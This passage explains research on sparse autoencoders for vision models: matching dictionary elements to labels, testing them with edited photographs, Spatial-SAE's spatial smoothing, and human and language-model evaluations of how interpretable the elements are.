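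They counted an element as active whenever its coefficient was above zero, and compared its active images with the images that had a given label. Precision P is the share of active images that have the label, and recall R is the share of labeled images on which the element is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 20 of 100 photographs show dogs, 12 of them poodles and 8 terriers. An element for poodles has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6 for the label "dog", so its F1 score is 0.75. Together with an element for terriers, it would reach 1. To allow for such splits, Klotz and colleagues match each label to a small group of elements:

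1. Find the element whose active images best match the labeled images, with more weight on precision than on recall.
2. Set aside the labeled images that this element covers.
3. Find the element that best matches the labeled images that remain.
4. Count an image as positive if any chosen element is active on it, and continue until another element no longer improves the F1 score or the group has three elements.

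Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a label by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also trained a linear probe for each label as an upper bound.

Groups of elements matched the labels better than single elements did for every type of SAE. For CLIP and the bird attributes, the best dictionary size was 256 elements for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries have fewer elements than CLIP's layer has neurons, so an overcomplete dictionary brought no benefit for those two types. On the birds, every SAE matched the labels much less well than linear probes did, so CLIP's activations contain much information about these attributes that the SAEs did not isolate.

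Part of this shortfall may come from the matching rule. It treats a group as active when any of its elements is, which suits a concept that has split into subtypes, such as "dog" into poodles and terriers. But many bird attributes require two things at once. If one element responds to stripes and another to bellies, "stripes or belly" covers nearly every bird, while the label requires stripes on the belly. A dictionary could represent both parts well and still score badly, whereas a probe can weigh the evidence from both. The size of the CUB training set may also contribute to the shortfall, since about 6,000 photographs is very few for a dictionary of 4,096 elements. Matches were notably better for the COCO labels, which name whole objects.

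### Testing the matches with edited photographs

An element can match a label without responding to what the label names. For instance, an element that responds to water might match the label for a duck's bill shape. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. In COCO photographs, they removed all instances of one kind of object. They produced 2,933 pairs of bird photographs and 2,534 pairs of COCO photographs.

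For an attribute that the edit adds, Δadd is the share of pairs in which its matched elements switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Δrem is the same quantity for the attribute that the edit removes. The score is

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Suppose an edit replaces a solid breast with a striped one. If the elements for "striped" switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, Δadd is 0.35. If the elements for "solid" switch off in 30% and on in 10%, Δrem is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects.

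Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, as they should. The similarity score that Pach and colleagues used to compare neurons with dictionary elements failed this check, because its average barely changed when untrained SAEs replaced trained ones.

For TopK on the birds, elements matched the labels better as the dictionary grew, but the score on edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, this score fell in the larger dictionaries for TopK and BatchTopK, but only at 4,096 elements for JumpReLU. Matryoshka SAEs did best with 2,048 elements, although their scores were lower overall. Large dictionaries evidently contain elements that correlate with a label but do not respond reliably when the labeled property changes.

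Faulty edits probably don't explain the decline, since every dictionary was tested on the same pairs. People checked all the COCO pairs and rejected 36% of those that an automatic check had accepted, mostly because part of the object remained. For the birds, people reviewed only the pairs that a classifier had flagged, and a later blind check suggests that about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty.

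The limit of three elements is a more serious objection. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 elements per label in one TopK SAE, about half of the bird attributes used more than five. If larger dictionaries divide concepts among more elements, a test limited to three will miss part of the response. The large dictionaries would then still contain the information, but a person would have to inspect many elements to find one attribute.

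### How one concept splits into several elements

A concept can also split without feature absorption, when several elements of an SAE trained on image patches divide a single region among them. One element might cover some patches of a lawn and another the rest, so a map of either would have holes. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, attribute this to the training objective, which adds up a separate loss for each patch.

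Suppose a layer has two neurons, sunlit grass produces the activations (2, 1), and shaded grass produces (1, 2). Each patch may use only one dictionary element.

1. A single "grass" element in the direction (1, 1) rebuilds both kinds of patch as (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.5 each.
2. Two elements in the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) rebuild both exactly, and each patch still uses only one.
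3. The SAE therefore has a reason to learn two elements, as long as the dictionary has room for them.
4. If sun and shade alternate across the lawn, neighboring patches use different elements, but this adds nothing to the cost.

Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the patches of an image, together with their codes, leaves the SAE objective unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't favor dictionary elements that cover connected regions. Minimizing it amounts to assuming that the codes of different patches are independent, but patches in real images depend on each other. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbors predicted its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

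### Making neighboring patches agree

The remedy that Mencattini and colleagues propose, Spatial-SAE, gives each patch two codes. The smooth code S represents what a patch shares with its neighbors, and the local code R represents what is left, such as an edge or a small object. With equal weights for all neighbors, training minimizes

½‖A − (S + R)Dᵀ‖² + λₛ‖S‖₁ + λᵣ‖R‖₁ + (μ/2)[Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ‖R‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

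where both sums run over pairs of neighboring patches. The first sum makes it costly for the smooth code to change from one patch to the next. The second has a minus sign, so it favors local codes that differ between neighbors, and the term κ‖R‖² keeps this reward from growing without limit. Setting μ to zero removes the spatial terms.

This calculation uses one sunlit patch next to a shaded one from the lawn example and leaves out the local code and the sparsity penalties. The single "grass" element has a reconstruction loss of ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and the same coefficient on both patches, so the spatial terms add nothing. With the two specialized elements, the reconstruction loss is zero, but the patches' codes are (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24), so the spatial terms add 5μ. The single element has the lower total loss whenever μ is above 0.1.

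The encoder computes a patch's smooth code from the neighboring patches alone. It subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the patch's activations and computes the local code from the remainder. Each code has its own part of the dictionary.

Mencattini and colleagues first compared each Spatial-SAE with an ordinary SAE in 300 settings, using synthetic data with known concepts, some spread over regions and others confined to small spots. Spatial-SAE was better at identifying where concepts were present in every setting for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% of settings for ReLU. It reconstructed the data less accurately in every setting except with JumpReLU. The test favors Spatial-SAE because the synthetic concepts had the spatial continuity that the method assumes, although the researchers avoided generating the data from exactly the same model.

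They then trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, a set of scene photographs with a label for nearly every pixel. For each label, they divided the F1 score of the best element by that of a linear probe. The average ratio rose from 57.5% for an ordinary TopK SAE to 65.4% for the spatial version. They also compared pairs of patches the same distance apart, measuring how much more alike the patches' codes were within a labeled region than across its boundary. This score rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures improved for all four types of SAE.

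The probes performed better than either kind of SAE, so the representation is not the main obstacle to matching the labels. The ordinary SAE's separate elements for sunlit and shaded grass may not be a mistake, since the two look different and the distinction may be useful. ADE20K's labels cover whole regions such as walls and floors, so any method that smooths the codes is likely to match them better.

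The smoothing also makes reconstruction considerably worse. Spatial-SAE's explained variance was lower than the ordinary SAE's by 0.11 for the slowest variation across an image and by 0.37 for the finest detail. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts mostly do not lie in this fine detail, but the DINOv2 concepts that were most important for outlining objects followed edges, and a method that reconstructs fine detail poorly may lose such concepts. A language model also rated Spatial-SAE's elements as clearer, but it remains unknown whether people would agree.

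### What labels leave out

An element that matches no label may be noise or may represent a pattern that nobody labeled. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched elements respond to backgrounds or simple visual properties that matter to the model. The share of matched elements is therefore at best a lower limit on the share of meaningful ones, and some matches will be accidental.

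Labels also fix a level of detail. In the earlier example, a perfect "poodle" element scores only 0.75 for "dog" because of the choice of label. People also name concepts at different levels of detail. In the study of ACE, some wrote "person" and others "face" for the same segments. Labels are more useful for comparing dictionaries on the same images than for deciding whether an element is meaningful, but the comparison still favors methods whose concepts match the labels in size and level of detail.

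### Pointing to a concept and describing it

Studies with people avoid a fixed list of labels, but their tasks can also be flawed. In the earlier comparisons of neurons, people chose which of two photographs activated a neuron strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each neuron's activation range, which contain almost no information about what it detects. Accuracy should then have been about 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. People could evidently rule out one photograph because it resembled the weakly activating examples. The original accuracies therefore overstate how well people understood the neurons, and by different amounts for different networks.

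Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks and used them to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections without class labels and then adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

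The researchers trained a TopK SAE on each model's last layer, with ten times as many elements as the layer had neurons. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three elements that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different elements per model. For each element, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it was active in those photographs, and a synthetic image.

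In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the element to be active in a new photograph. The score depends on how the heatmap value at that point ranks among all the pixels. A pixel with the average value scores 50, and one with the maximum value scores 100. If the average value ranks above 80% of the pixels and the clicked value above 90%, the click is halfway in rank between the average and the maximum, so it scores 75.

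In the second task, participants described the element in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measured how well each description fitted the strongly activating photographs. A mismatched description would score 0.19 on average. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same element were. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

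| Model | Pointing | Pointing, other heatmaps | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

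People pointed much more accurately than chance for every model, so they could often tell what an element responded to. Their confidence was a poor guide to their performance, since it was highest for DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement.

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are harder to understand than a supervised model of the same size. They examined the models' representations only through SAEs, so they checked whether SAE quality could explain the gap. ViT-S and ViT-B had almost identical reconstruction accuracy, but their pointing scores differed by nearly six points. Counting only elements that also appeared in a second SAE with another random seed changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points. Poor SAE training is therefore an unlikely explanation, though another type of dictionary might divide the same representations into clearer elements.

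The choice of heatmap matters more. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The selection of elements probably also favors the supervised models, because the chosen elements are those that help recognize ImageNet classes. A model that learned from class labels is likely to have clear elements for those classes, while a foundation model's clearest elements may be useful for other tasks. DINOv2 and SigLIP look harder to understand on almost every measure, but the evidence against DINOv3 and CLIP is weaker.

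The study also found no significant correlation between a model's scores in the human evaluation and its performance on three vision tasks, but six models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. The correlation between segmentation performance and how well the descriptions fit was −0.77 (p = 0.072), which would be strong if it held in a larger sample.

Models whose elements were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for pointing. This partly supports the aim of Spatial-SAE, since a connected area is easier to point to than scattered patches. But a connected area can also be large, as it would be for an element that represents a whole wall.

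### Using language models in place of people

Testing thousands of elements with people is expensive. In research on language models, a common substitute is to have one model explain an element and then test whether the explanation predicts its activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method to images:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for every square.
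2. Take five images that strongly activate an element, and give the captions and the element's activation in each square to Gemma, a language model, which proposes a concept.
3. Give Gemma this concept and the captions of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and have it predict the activation in each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

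A score of 1 means the explanation predicts the element perfectly, and 0 means it predicts nothing. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero in one setting, so the captions contain relevant information.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, each with three sets of photographs. The table averages the prediction scores over the nine combinations and gives the range of the other results. The last column shows the similarity score of Pach and colleagues.

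| SAE | Share of elements active | Variance explained | Prediction score | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 | 0.002–0.058 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All three reconstruct the activations well, but the explanations predict only a small part of what most elements do. The paper treats this as evidence that good reconstruction does not make an SAE understandable, which agrees with the other studies. The result is weaker evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions, because a dictionary may have failed to find those directions.

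The settings also make the ReLU and TopK results hard to generalize. An SAE with half of its elements active at once is barely sparse, and even the TopK SAEs had 20% active, compared with about 0.5% in the study by Colin and colleagues. MP-SAE, the only type with a very sparse code, had the highest average score, 0.35. That is still low, which may be partly because a short caption of one square of a photograph omits most of its visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

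In a small survey to check the method against people, sixteen participants explained two MP-SAE elements and predicted their activations in new images. Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' across 14 images (r = 0.62), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma also predicted better than the average participant, with 0.66 against 0.51 for an element that responds to branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for one that responds to water. Branches and water are familiar things with short names, so the survey cannot show how well the method works for concepts that are hard to put into words.

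The two automatic measures also disagreed. MP-SAE had the highest average prediction score but the lowest similarity scores, and the measures were not strongly correlated across all 27 combinations. They cannot both be good indicators of what people recognize, and a survey of two elements is too small to show which is better.
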